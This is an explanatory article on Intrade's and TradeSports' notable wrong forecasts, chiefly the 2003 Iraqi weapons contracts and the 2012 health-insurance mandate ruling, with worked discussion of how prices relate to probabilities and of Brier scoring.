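# Intrade's notable wrong forecasts, from Iraqi weapons to the 2012 health-care ruling

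## How to read an Intrade price, and what counts as a wrong forecast

Intrade was a prediction market, an online exchange in Dublin where people bet real money on public events such as elections, court rulings and wars. Its prices ran from 0 to 100, and journalists and scholars quoted them as percentage chances, so a price of 75 was reported as a 75 percent chance. Two wrong forecasts in particular are associated with Intrade. In 2003 traders on its sister exchange, TradeSports, thought it likely that weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq, but none were. In 2012 Intrade's own traders expected the US Supreme Court to strike down the individual mandate, the requirement in the 2010 Affordable Care Act that most Americans have health insurance or pay a penalty, but the Court upheld it. How bad those forecasts were depends on what an Intrade price measured.

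### One company, two exchanges

Intrade and TradeSports both belonged to a Dublin firm, Trade Exchange Network. In *Making a market in almost anything*, a profile for Fortune, Serwer (2005) described them as sister websites with some 46,000 members, who traded about 200,000 contracts a day. TradeSports listed mostly sports contracts, but also political and military ones. The early ownership is less clear. In the usual account, TradeSports acquired Intrade in 2003. But the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and options, sued the business in November 2012 and alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) that Trade Exchange Network had owned Intrade since at least 2001. By 2004, one company ran both sites.

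After the lawsuit, Intrade asked its American customers to close their accounts, and on 10 March 2013 it stopped trading altogether. The Irish Times' *Intrade ceases trading activity* (2013) gives the company's reason as an investigation into possible financial irregularities. Intrade closed every open contract at that day's market value. Bets on undecided questions, such as the choice of the next pope, therefore ended at an intermediate price, and nobody can mark them right or wrong.

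### A trade at 75

An Intrade contract was a bet that paid $10 if a stated event happened by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Its price was quoted in points out of 100, each worth ten cents. Academic papers often describe contracts that pay $1 or $100, but the arithmetic is the same. Once the event had happened, or the date had passed without it, the exchange ruled on the outcome. This ruling, called the settlement, fixed the contract's final value at 100 or 0. By its own account, Intrade never took a side. It matched buyers with sellers, and in 2005 it charged each of them 4 cents a contract. Traders could also sell before settlement, so someone who bought a contract at 60 could sell it at 75 the next day and make $1.50.

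The buyer of a contract trading at 75 pays $7.50. If the event happens, she collects $10, a profit of $2.50, and if it does not, she loses the $7.50. The seller risks $2.50 to win $7.50.

Now suppose the seller thinks the event has a 50 percent chance. He expects to win $7.50 half the time and to lose $2.50 half the time:

0.5 × $7.50 − 0.5 × $2.50 = $2.50

That is a good return on a stake of $2.50, so he should want to sell more. A buyer who shared his opinion would expect to lose the same amount on every contract. In general, someone who puts the chance of the event at *q* expects to make $10 × (*q* − 0.75) per contract by buying, which is a gain only if *q* is above 75 percent. Someone who puts it at exactly 75 percent expects no profit from either buying or selling.

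The case for reading a price as a probability is that traders can profit by betting against prices they think are wrong. If a contract trades at 75 but bettors think the chance is nearer 50, they sell, which pushes the price down until selling no longer looks profitable. Serwer gives an example from the summer of 2005. The day after President Bush named John Roberts to the Supreme Court, the contract on his confirmation opened at 81. Ten contracts cost $81 and would earn a profit of $19 before commission if Roberts was confirmed, so a buyer had to think his chances were better than 81 percent, or nearer 82 percent after commission.

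### Whose probability?

The arithmetic shows what each trader must believe in order to trade, but not how thousands of different beliefs combine into one number. In *Prediction Markets*, an influential early survey, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) equated the price with the market's probability by assuming that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected winnings. They thought this assumption reasonable for stakes this small.

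Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, also assumed risk-neutral traders but reached a different conclusion. In his model, published in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005), every trader has a fixed budget whose size is unrelated to his opinion. A risk-neutral trader who sees even a slight advantage bets the whole budget on it. *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz 2006) illustrates the result with traders who each risk $100 on a contract that costs $0.667 and pays $1. A buyer can afford 150 contracts, while a seller, who puts up only $0.333 on each, can afford 300. Purchases must equal sales, so the market balances only when there are two buyers for every seller.

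At a price of 75 on Intrade the imbalance is greater. With $300 each, a buyer can take 40 contracts and a seller 120, so the market needs three buyers for every seller. The price then shows only that three quarters of the traders think the chance is above 75 percent, not how far above, or how far below the others are. Manski calculates that if *p* is the price as a fraction, the traders' average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², or from about 56 to about 94 percent at a price of 75. The average is lowest when three quarters of the traders hold beliefs barely above 75 percent and the rest think the event impossible, and highest when three quarters are certain of the event and the rest are just under 75 percent. When the objection first circulated in 2004, Marginal Revolution's *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* applied it to the TradeSports contract on Bush's re-election,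 then selling for around $7, which most people took to mean a 70 percent chance.

The weak point of the model is the trader who stakes everything on a tiny edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced him with a more cautious one, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth, so that each further dollar matters less to him than the last. For a contract that pays $1 at price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then wants to hold

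*x* = *y* (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. The size of the bet now grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Take two people with $300 each and an Intrade contract at 75. One thinks the chance is 80 percent and buys eight contracts, at a cost of $60. The other thinks it is 70 percent and sells eight, at a risk of $20. Their orders cancel and the price stays at 75, midway between their opinions. Summed over all traders, demand and supply balance exactly where the price equals the average belief, provided that wealth and opinion are unrelated. If richer traders lean one way, the price is an average that gives their views more weight.

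The price exactly equals the average belief only in special cases such as this one, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also calculated prices for other attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the two typically differed by less than one point. The gap widened as beliefs spread further apart, and it was largest for very likely and very unlikely events. The price moved towards 50 when traders were bold and towards 0 or 100 when they were very cautious.

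Manski calls prices near 50 the least informative, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz expect them to be among the most accurate, because the two analyses allow for different spreads of opinion. Manski's limits cover every possible spread, including a crowd split between near-certainty and flat denial. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that opinions cluster fairly evenly around a middle. They tested the idea with figures from the eve of the 2004 election, when the Bush contract traded at 55 and polls showed that about 62 percent of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Every pattern of belief they fitted to those two figures had an average close to 55. The test makes the strong assumption that traders thought like the public. Still, few people bet their whole budget on a one-point advantage, and the sounder reading of a mid-range price is roughly what the traders believed on average. Manski accepted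 the logarithmic result in his final version, but still argued that a price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together, and that nobody can separate the three using the price alone.

The average belief can still be wrong. Averaging helps when each trader has a little private information and the traders' errors are independent, because the errors then cancel. An error that all the traders share, perhaps because they relied on the same mistaken public reports, remains in the price.

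### Misses, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest test counts a forecast as wrong if the price was above 50 and the event did not happen, or below 50 and it did. Serwer judged Intrade's 2004 Senate forecasts this way and found 33 races right and one, Alaska, wrong. However, this test treats a price of 51 and a price of 99 as the same forecast.

It also faults a market for prices that correctly reflect uncertainty. Prices are calibrated if about 75 percent of the events that trade at 75 happen, about 20 percent of those that trade at 20, and so on. A perfectly calibrated exchange with a hundred contracts at 75 will produce about 25 misses. An exchange with none would be suspect, since its prices should have been higher. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single miss at 75, which is expected a quarter of the time, can neither establish nor refute the claim that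 the exchange was well calibrated.

A single forecast can still be scored. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75 percent scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who claims no knowledge.

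Because the gap is squared, confident errors are penalized heavily, and a miss at 90 scores 0.81. Over many contracts, though, some confidence can improve the average. If three quarters of the events priced at 75 happen, the average score is 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 every time. The two scores are equal if 62.5 percent of the events happen, and below that rate saying 50 is better.

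Both measures depend on which day's price is used. For weeks in late 2003, a contract on the capture of Saddam Hussein by the end of December traded around 9. On 11 December it jumped to 30 with no public news. Two days later American soldiers found him, and the contract settled at 100. Serwer describes this as a triumph of the market, and the jump was certainly well timed. But 30 is below 50, so the simple count treats the forecast as wrong even after the jump. The Brier score improved from 0.83 at a price of 9 to 0.49 at a price of 30, which is still worse than the 0.25 for a price of 50.

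### The North Korean missile contract

A forecast can be scored only against an agreed outcome, and a contract's official outcome can differ from what happened. In the summer of 2006 TradeSports listed a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July. North Korea fired several missiles on 4 July, American time. In the White House's *Press Briefing on North Korea Missile Launch* (2006), the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, told reporters that the long-range Taepodong-2 had failed, but that the short-range Scuds "went out about 275 miles". North Korean airspace reaches 12 nautical miles from the coast.

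However, the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. *From a reader*, a letter in National Review from a trader with money in the contract, quotes this requirement. The Department had said that the missiles landed in the Sea of Japan, but it had not explicitly said that they left North Korean airspace. The first statement does not strictly imply the second, because that sea borders North Korea. The exchange asked for confirmation. In a notice of 17 July, reproduced by skirchner (2006) in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, it announced that it had received none and would accept none from third parties. It then settled the contract at 0, and people who had correctly predicted a launch lost their money.

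Traders argued over the ruling for weeks. In the forum thread *north korean contract*, which james (2006) started, one participant pointed out that paying the buyers would have wronged the sellers, who had relied on the rules as written. Another replied that the Defense Department is part of the same administration as the White House, which had publicly stated the distance. Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, quoted a trader who thought the Pentagon spokesman's statements were confirmation enough. John Delaney, the exchange's chief executive, later defended the decision in an interview that the blog reprinted on the same page as Strumpf's *Copernican Principle*. He said the exchange had followed the strict wording over the "understood intention of the market", and called it a bad situation for everyone.

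Whoever was right, the dispute was over how the contract should settle, and it tells us little about forecasting. According to the letter in National Review, the contract last traded at 33.5 after the launches. That price has a respectable Brier score of 0.11 when measured against the settlement of 0, but a poor 0.44 when measured against the launch itself. Neither score shows how well traders foresaw the launch, because the price came afterward. By then, as Fortnow (2006) observed in *A Predictions Markets Mess*, the contract had become a bet on whether the Defense Department would acknowledge the launch. Judging the traders' foresight would require prices from before 4 July.

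## The 2003 contracts on finding weapons of mass destruction in Iraq

The contracts on Iraqi weapons had a much clearer outcome than the North Korean one. The US government had justified its March 2003 invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and TradeSports listed contracts on whether anyone would find them. Nobody found any, so the buyers lost their money.

### Four deadlines, one search

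CNN/Money (2003) reported that TradeSports had expanded beyond sports because its main customers were professional traders, and that it opened a contract on Saddam Hussein's fall in the autumn of 2002, as American threats grew. Ketcham (2003) reported in *The mother of all gambles* that bettors had staked almost $1 million on Saddam's fate by 20 March 2003.

The four weapons contracts that Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe paid if weapons were found by the end of May, June, July and September 2003 respectively. Any discovery that paid on one contract would also have paid on those with later deadlines, so a later deadline should never be cheaper than an earlier one. If July had traded at 25 and June at 30, a trader could have bought July, sold June and been sure of keeping the five-point difference, because the July contract would have covered any payout on June.

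Wolfers and Zitzewitz charted the average daily prices from spring to the end of September and found that the four contracts moved closely together. They took this as a sign that traders in each contract absorbed similar information at about the same time. It also means that the contracts amount to roughly one miss rather than four, since they all depended on the same search and the same beliefs about what Iraq was hiding.

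### How high did the prices go?

Reports of the contracts' peak price differ widely. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2005) wrote in *Information (In)Efficiency in Prediction Markets* that a contract on finding the weapons at times traded above 80. But Bailey (2003) reported in *Betting On Terror*, a *Reason* magazine article dated 30 July, that the July contract was at 5, down from a high of 29.

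Both figures can be right if they describe different contracts. If the July contract never traded above 29, the May and June contracts, which had earlier deadlines, should also have stayed below 29 while July was trading. The price above 80 would then have to belong to the September contract, or to May or June before July opened. A September price above 80 is hard to reconcile with prices that moved closely together. With July below 30, it would mean traders gave a better than 50 percent chance to a first discovery in August or September. Bailey's high may also cover only part of the July contract's life. Snowberg and his co-authors mention a single contract and do not give its deadline, so the question cannot be settled from the published figures.

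A price of 80 was a clear miss, with a Brier score of 0.64. On Bailey's figures, the July contract was never a miss, because its price of 29 was correctly below 50 and scores 0.08. The case against TradeSports therefore rests on the contract that passed 80.

### Finding weapons by a date

The contracts depended on whether someone would find the weapons by a deadline, not on whether Iraq had them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain that an exchange needs questions it can easily settle, which is why nobody listed a contract on "Weapons of Mass Destruction are not in Iraq". The price therefore combined the chance that weapons existed with the chance that searchers would find them by the deadline if they did.

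A hypothetical example shows how the two interact. Suppose traders think there is an 85 percent chance that the weapons exist and, if they do, a 70 percent chance of finding them by the deadline. The price should start near 60:

0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595

Now suppose that half of the 70 percent chance has passed without a discovery. There are two ways to have reached this point. Either there are no weapons, which had a 15 percent chance at the start, or there are weapons and the search has missed them so far, which had a chance of 0.85 × 0.65, or about 55 percent. Together these come to about 70 percent. The chance of a discovery in the time that remains was 0.85 × 0.35 at the start, or about 30 percent. Since the search has so far failed, the price should now be

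0.2975 / 0.7025 = 0.42

or 42 points. Continuing the calculation to the deadline gives these figures:

| Stage of the search | Price | Chance that weapons exist |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 85% |
| Half the chance of discovery used up | 42 | 79% |
| Deadline very close | 5 | 65% |
| Deadline passed | 0 | 63% |

The contract price falls to zero while belief in the weapons weakens only moderately, so a trader could lose money on every contract and still reasonably think the weapons were probably there.

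By the same arithmetic, a price above 80 was a bolder forecast than it looks, because traders had to be confident both that the weapons existed and that the search would find them in time. Traders who put the chance that weapons existed at 85 percent would have needed to think discovery by the deadline was about 94 percent likely if they existed.

### Poor information, and the cost of better

Public information about the weapons was "of dubious quality", Wolfers and Zitzewitz write, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the markets were as easily misled as public opinion. Averaging the traders' estimates could not remove the error because they shared it.

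But traders can also make money by finding out what others do not know, so somebody might have investigated the claims and bet against them. In a passage that John De Palma quotes in a letter on Midas Oracle's *Irak WMDs prediction markets*, Snowberg and his co-authors argue that new information cost too much. It was hard to bet against the White House's case, at least at first, because even a hundred empty warehouses would not have ruled out a hidden stockpile somewhere else, and finding one would have proved the government right.

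The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had described the general problem in 1976. In their model, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz summarize, information is expensive to collect. If prices already reflected all of it, traders couldn't recover the expense, so nobody would collect the information and prices would have nothing to reflect. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of their research, and larger errors can persist when research costs more. More recently, Christoph Siemroth applied the idea to prediction markets in a model where traders decide how much information to acquire instead of receiving it free.

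The rewards on TradeSports were small. Someone who sold a contract at 80 and turned out to be right made $8. The daily trading scale on Wolfers and Zitzewitz's chart goes up to only $5,000, while daily trading in the contracts on Saddam's fate had averaged more than that over the six months before the invasion. A few thousand dollars might repay a trader for reading weapons inspectors' reports closely, but not for investigating sites in Iraq.

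Still, the difficulty of proving absence explains why traders believed the weapons existed, but not why they seemed confident that someone would find them quickly. Sellers did not have to prove the weapons were absent, because they won if the deadline passed without a discovery. And if Iraq was too large for any search to rule the weapons out, it was also large enough for searchers to miss them for months, which should have kept the price down.

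In *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2012) called the weapons contracts an extreme case in which there was no information to aggregate, since the people in Iraq who might have known something were unlikely to be trading. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that direct knowledge was out of reach, but only because the market paid too little for it. He argued that plenty of easily obtained clues were available for a rough guess, and he was fairly sure that much of the trading relied on them. He proposed that whoever wants a better answer should subsidize the market, so that informed people have more to win. A reader commented under the post that a market with too small a subsidy can seem to work properly and still give poor forecasts, and that it may be hard to know how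 much would be enough.

Hanson is right that "no information" is an exaggeration, because each week of fruitless searching was evidence. But easily obtained clues help only if they do not all come from the same mistaken source, and Hanson does not say what the clues were.

Three months before the war, Saddam stunned his top commanders by telling them that he had no weapons of mass destruction, according to a New York Times report that De Palma cites. A general who believed him would have bet correctly by selling the contracts when they were trading in the spring of 2003. De Palma infers that the generals too would have bet wrongly, but that would have been true in the autumn of 2002, before Saddam told them.

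### The seller's deposit

De Palma also recalls Wolfers using the weapons market in a talk as an example of inefficient pricing, and wonders whether contracts of this kind tend to be overpriced. He adds that such a pattern would be hard to interpret, because it could simply reflect the margin that sellers must post, a deposit that covers their possible loss.

The effect does occur when prices are low. At a price of 5, a seller must deposit $9.50 to make 50 cents, and the money is tied up until settlement. Many people who think the contract is worth only 1 or 2 will not bother to sell, so the price stays where it is. The blog Bayesian Investor describes the same imbalance in Intrade's contracts on Ron Paul, a long-shot presidential candidate, where traders who bet against Paul had to tie up far more money than those who bet on him.

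Margin requirements can deter sellers when a contract's price is low, but at 80 the seller deposits only $2 to make $8, while the buyer ties up $8. They could have kept the July contract at 5 when it should have been at 2, but they cannot explain why anyone paid more than 80. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also doubted that a shortage of money would hold back informed traders in such small markets, where exchanges typically don't restrict selling.

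### Was the falling price a warning?

Bailey thought the market was working. He was defending a Pentagon plan for a futures market in Middle Eastern politics, which the Defense Department had just dropped after senators attacked it. The July contract was at 5, and he asked whether the low price might "tell us something about the value of 'intelligence' gathered the old fashioned way".

The price was weaker evidence than Bailey supposed, because he was writing on 30 July about a contract that expired at the end of the month. Almost any contract on an unfinished search will be cheap the day before its deadline. In the hypothetical example above, a price of 5 corresponds to a 65 percent chance that the weapons exist. The September contract would have been a better guide, but Bailey does not give its price.

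If his other figure is right and the July contract never rose above 29, its traders always thought discovery by the end of that month was unlikely, and they were right. But they may still have believed the intelligence. A trader who was 85 percent sure the weapons existed would have priced the contract at 29 if he gave searchers about a one-in-three chance of finding them in time.

### The threat-level contract

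In 2003 TradeSports also listed a contract on each color of the Department of Homeland Security's terrorism alert, and these contracts raised the same question about what traders could know. Shortly before Christmas, the department moved the alert up from Yellow to Orange. In *Actually Existing Terrorism Futures*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Daniel Davies (2003) checked whether traders had seen the change coming. In the days before, the price of the Orange contract had been drifting down and Yellow's had been drifting up. Overnight, Orange jumped from 11 to 88 and Yellow dropped from 86 to 12.

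Davies concluded that the traders had no useful information about the alert. He also thought that TradeSports' political and financial contracts had too few traders to keep prices sensible. After the change, for instance, a buyer of Orange at 88 would make 12 points if the level stayed at Orange. Someone who instead sold Red at 5 and Yellow at 10 would make 15 points in that case, and would also do better under every other color. In a busy market, traders would quickly have removed this inconsistency.

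A commenter called Decnavda replied that this was one anecdote, and that only a statistical study of many contracts could discredit the prices. Davies answered that he was relying on the pattern of prices, not complaining about a failed prediction. The sudden jump, he argued, proved that the news had come as a complete surprise. As far as he could see, TradeSports had never beaten the assumption that tomorrow will be the same as today.

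The journalist James Surowiecki, who was then writing a book about group judgment, agreed that TradeSports had "totally failed" on the alert. But he thought it was hasty to dismiss such markets while Americans, who were more likely to know something about it, could not legally trade. Another commenter doubted that the government employees with the best information would be allowed to trade anyway.

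Decnavda was right that one surprise proves little. An 11 percent chance may have been a sensible estimate for someone who knew only what was in the newspapers. Davies was also right about this contract, but on a different point. A price can be well calibrated and still add nothing to public knowledge, and if traders had received any hint of the change, the price of the Orange contract should have been rising. But one price history cannot establish that traders never have such hints. The well-timed jump in the contract on Saddam's capture earlier that month, which Serwer credits to a few investors' hunch, is also a single case. Anyone who accepts it as evidence for the markets has to accept the threat-level contract as evidence against them.

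## The 2012 market on the health-insurance mandate

Intrade's other well-known miss was its market on the health-insurance mandate, whose price is easier to trace than the weapons prices because American news organizations quoted it throughout the spring of 2012. The contract paid $10 if the Supreme Court were "to rule individual mandate unconstitutional before midnight ET 31 Dec 2012", wording that appears in Scientific American's *Care to Wager on the Supreme Court's ACA Ruling?*. The Court was due to rule by the end of June, so the deadline hardly mattered. Unlike the weapons contracts, this one would not lose value merely because time passed, so its price was the traders' estimate of the chance that the Court would strike the mandate down.

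### From 35 to nearly 80

The contract opened at 37 on 30 January 2011 and stayed near that level for more than a year, with little trading, according to Vaughan Williams (2014), in *The US Supreme Court and the 'Affordable Care Act'*, a study of how different forecasters handled the case. On 25 March 2012, the day before three days of oral arguments, it was at 35. The conservative justices then questioned the government's lawyer, Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, so harshly that the price passed 60 within two days, according to an ABC News Radio report in East Idaho News, *Betting Markets Predict Supreme Court Will Strike Down Individual Mandate*. By early May it had slipped to about 58, according to KFF Health News' *These Health Law Bets Aren't A Figure Of Speech*. HuffPost put the June peak at nearly 80.

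Accounts of the final price differ. HuffPost reports about 70 just before the ruling on 28 June, and Newstalk KGVO's *The Supreme Court has Made It's Decision* gives 71 that morning. ABC reported 75 before the ruling, and Vaughan Williams describes the price as "approaching 80" the day before it. The figures are consistent if the price fell several points in the last day.

Since the Court upheld the mandate, the Brier score rose and fell with the price:

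| Date | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2011 | 37 | 0.14 |
| 25 March 2012 | 35 | 0.12 |
| Early May | 58 | 0.34 |
| June peak | nearly 80 | about 0.64 |
| Morning of 28 June | 71 | 0.50 |

Until the oral arguments, the price was below 50, which correctly implied that the Court would probably uphold the mandate. Four hours after the ruling, the price had fallen by 97 percent, so traders had little doubt about how Intrade would settle the contract.

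The amount of trading is harder to establish. Scientific American wrote in late June that more than 21,000 people had put money on the question and that it was among the site's most active that week. But Washington Free Beacon's *Odds on Obamacare* mentions only "more than 1,000 shares" over a week, at prices of up to $8.50. That would be at most a few thousand dollars' worth, which seems too little for one of the site's busiest contracts. If the lower figure is right, this was a thin market, and one determined buyer could have pushed the price up for a while. Thin trading cannot explain the whole error, though, because the price was above 50 in every report from the end of March to the ruling, so anyone who disagreed had three months to sell.

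### Two majorities

Congress can pass a law only under a power that the Constitution gives it, and the government offered two for the mandate. Its main defence was the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. The Court had read this power broadly. In 1942 it let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for his own household and livestock, and in 2005 it let Congress ban home-grown marijuana. The government's fallback was the power to tax. It argued that the mandate was merely a tax on people who went without insurance.

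The Court first considered whether the case was barred by the Anti-Injunction Act, which stops people from challenging a tax before they have paid it. Nobody would owe anything under the mandate until 2014, but Congress had called the payment a penalty, not a tax, so the justices held that the Act did not apply and went on to the main question.

Chief Justice John Roberts and the four other conservatives, Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, rejected the Commerce Clause defence. Roberts wrote that Congress may regulate commerce but may not compel people to engage in it. The five justices also rejected the argument that the mandate was a "necessary and proper" part of the law's other insurance reforms.

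Roberts then turned to the tax argument. If a law has two possible meanings and one would be unconstitutional, courts should choose the other if it is reasonable, even if it is not the most natural reading. The payment cost far less than insurance, the Internal Revenue Service collected it, and people who paid it suffered no other legal consequence. Roberts concluded that it could count as a tax, which Congress had the power to impose. The four liberals, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, joined him in upholding the mandate on that ground. The other conservatives objected that he was rewriting the statute.

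Roberts was the only justice in both majorities. Five justices had rejected the defence that most people were watching, and the mandate survived anyway.

### Did traders overlook the tax argument?

The mandate would fall only if both defences failed, so the price should have been the chance that the Commerce Clause defence would fail, multiplied by the chance that the tax defence would then fail too. Suppose traders were 85 percent sure of the first. A price of 75 then implies that they were about 88 percent sure of the second:

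0.75 / 0.85 = 0.88

Other combinations give the same price. Traders might have been certain that the Commerce Clause defence would lose and given the tax argument a 25 percent chance of saving the law, or they might have given the Commerce Clause defence a 25 percent chance and never considered the tax argument. Vaughan Williams suggests that forecasters could have been asked about the two powers separately. Separate Intrade contracts would have shown which belief was mistaken.

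Traders seem to have neglected the tax argument, or at least strongly doubted it. Lower courts had uniformly rejected it, and even the law's supporters considered it a long shot, according to a CBS News report by Jan Crawford that Blackman (2012) quotes at length in *Jan Crawford on Roberts's Switch in Time*. Giving it a low probability was therefore defensible.

According to HuffPost, the traders had missed clues in the oral arguments. Roberts had asked Verrilli why Congress didn't call the payment a tax. Verrilli answered that "penalty" might have seemed more effective, but that the tax authorities would collect it with people's April returns. Roberts repeated the first part of the answer without challenging it. Vaughan Williams considers this exchange important and proposes that researchers look for other moments when an apparently hostile justice helps a lawyer clarify his case. The idea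 is worth testing, but he picked this example knowing how Roberts had voted. On the day, Roberts directed 83 percent of his words at Verrilli, and a listener had little reason to think this exchange mattered more than the rest.

The first television reports of the ruling show how easily people assumed that the law depended on the Commerce Clause. *We're getting wildly differing assessments*, by SCOTUSblog co-founder Tom Goldstein, reconstructs the minutes after the Court released its opinion. Producers for CNN and Fox News read on the second page of the official summary that the mandate was not a valid use of the commerce power. CNN's producer told his network that the mandate seemed to have been struck down, and Fox's said he was "100%" sure. The tax holding was on the next page. CNN's producer reached it within moments and said "Wait, wait", but the network was already announcing the wrong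 result. Bloomberg's reporters turned the page before publishing and reported the correct result 52 seconds after Roberts began to speak. Verrilli, listening in the courtroom, was almost certain for several minutes that he had lost.

Although the producers had the decision in their hands and the traders were forecasting it before anyone outside the Court had seen it, both groups assumed that the government would lose the case if it lost its main argument. Goldstein avoided this mistake partly because he had warned his team the day before that the government might lose on the Commerce Clause but win on another ground.

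### What other forecasters expected

Lawyers who knew the Court well were also swayed by the oral arguments. Purple Strategies' *Affordable Care Act Survey* (2012) asked 38 former clerks of the sitting justices and 18 lawyers who had argued before the Court how likely it was to strike down the mandate. Their average answer rose from 35 percent in the week before the arguments, the same as Intrade's price on 25 March, to 57 percent in early June. Seventy percent said the justices had sounded more skeptical of the law than they expected, and nobody said less. One respondent, who had predicted that as many as eight justices would uphold the law, wrote "I feel like a dope". Another had become less confident that the mandate would fall, because the liberal justices had seemed too cheerful since March for people about to lose, but added that this was probably reading too much into their mood.

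In early May, 54 percent of players on FantasySCOTUS, a free online game in which people predict Supreme Court decisions, expected the Court to strike down the mandate. This share is not a probability, because if every player had thought the chance was 51 percent, all of them would have predicted that the mandate would fall. High-school students in a version of the game split 57 to 43 the same way, according to a post by the statistician Nate Silver reproduced in *Nate Silver Writes on New York Times Blog* (Blackman, 2012). Neither group changed its mind much after the oral arguments. A game official told KFF Health News that players perhaps paid more attention to legal logic than to media coverage.

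Estimates by Ana Gupte, a stock analyst at Bernstein Research, implied at least a 65 percent chance that the Court would strike down the mandate, higher than Intrade's 58 percent at the time. The 50 percent that KFF Health News reported as her estimate covered only the outcome in which the Court struck down the mandate together with the rules that required insurers to accept everyone. She gave another 15 percent to the Court striking down the whole law.

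The traders expected broadly the same outcome as other forecasters, but by June they were more confident. The lawyers' 57 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.32, half that of the contract at its peak.

Several prominent people nevertheless predicted that the mandate would survive. Vaughan Williams collected their forecasts:

- Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, wrote in March 2010 that the Court would uphold it under the taxing power.
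- Orin Kerr, another law professor, put the chance of courts striking it down at less than 1 percent that same month.
- Linda Greenhouse, who wrote about the Court for the New York Times, expected the law to win "by a wide margin" a few days before the arguments.
- Laurence Tribe of Harvard predicted on 26 June 2012 that the Court would uphold the entire law.
- Goldstein predicted a day later that the mandate would survive and that Roberts would write the opinion.
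- Paula Dwyer, an editorial writer at Bloomberg View, forecast a 5–4 vote and named the right justices on each side.

With so many predictions, some were bound to be right, and several were right for the wrong reason. Greenhouse, and Kerr in a later forecast, relied on the Court's broad reading of the commerce power, which five justices refused to extend to the mandate. A trader who expected the Commerce Clause defence to fail judged that part of the case better than they did but still lost money. Goldstein correctly predicted both the ruling on the mandate and who would write the opinion, but also expected the Court to uphold the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Seven justices found the expansion's terms unconstitutional.

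### Models, experts and markets

Vaughan Williams also compared the traders with statistical models. In 2011, the political scientists Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman had modelled how the justices would vote. Using ideology alone, their model predicted that the law would be struck down 5–4. When they added each justice's respect for precedent, the chance of that fell to 30 percent, mostly because Kennedy became almost equally likely to vote either way. The final forecast correctly favoured the law's survival, but Kennedy voted to strike it down, and the precedents that were supposed to save it did not persuade a majority.

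Another political scientist, Michael Evans, counted the words each justice addressed to the two sides, on the theory that justices speak more to the side they oppose. Four justices spoke mostly to Verrilli, and Thomas, who was silent, was sure to oppose him, so Evans predicted a 5–4 defeat. But across all the justices, 54 percent of the words went to the law's opponents. In a study of 2,952 earlier cases that Vaughan Williams cites, the side that had appealed to the Court, here the government, won 72 percent of the time when it received fewer words than the other side. The oral arguments could therefore support either forecast, depending on how the words were counted, and a jump of more than 25 points was a strong reaction to such ambiguous evidence.

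The most successful group in the comparison was a panel of academics, journalists and lawyers whom the American Bar Association polled, apparently before the arguments. Eighty-five percent expected the Court to uphold the law. Sixty-nine percent expected Roberts to vote for the mandate and 53 percent expected Kennedy to, although most commentators thought Kennedy was the likelier swing vote.

Vaughan Williams concludes that Intrade performed poorly, especially after the arguments, but that the case does not clearly favour any one method. He is right to be cautious, since a single ruling cannot rank them. However, he reverses the clerks' and lawyers' two averages, which makes their forecasts appear to improve after the arguments. Their average actually rose from 35 percent to 57, moving away from the right answer as Intrade did. The corrected figures strengthen his observation that experts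 did best before the arguments, which was also true of the traders.

### The stock market was surprised too

The ruling moved the shares of health-care companies, which suggests that their investors, who had far more money at stake than Intrade's small group of traders, had also misjudged the case. Hartley (2012), in *Health Care Reform and Health Care Stocks*, measured the effect with an event study, which compares share prices after some news with what the general movement of the market would predict. Over two days, managed-care companies, which sell health insurance, lost 6.7 percent relative to that prediction, or about $6.9 billion. Hospital companies gained 3.2 percent.

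The opposite movements make sense because, without the mandate, hospitals would have treated more patients who couldn't pay, while many insurers could have been choosier about their customers. *Key Stakeholders' Stock Returns and the Affordable Care Act* (Blau, Daines and colleagues, 2016) found the same split between insurers and health-care providers, although returns for the health sector as a whole were fairly normal in the days around the ruling. Investors had evidently thought there was a substantial chance that the mandate would be struck down.

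The size of the fall is not enough to determine how large that chance was. Suppose that striking down the mandate would have raised the value of an insurer's shares by *D*. If investors put the probability at *p*, the price before the ruling includes *p* × *D*, which the shares lose when the mandate survives. A fall of 6.7 percent could mean a probability of 75 percent and a *D* of about 9 percent of the share price, or a probability of 50 percent and a *D* of about 13 percent.

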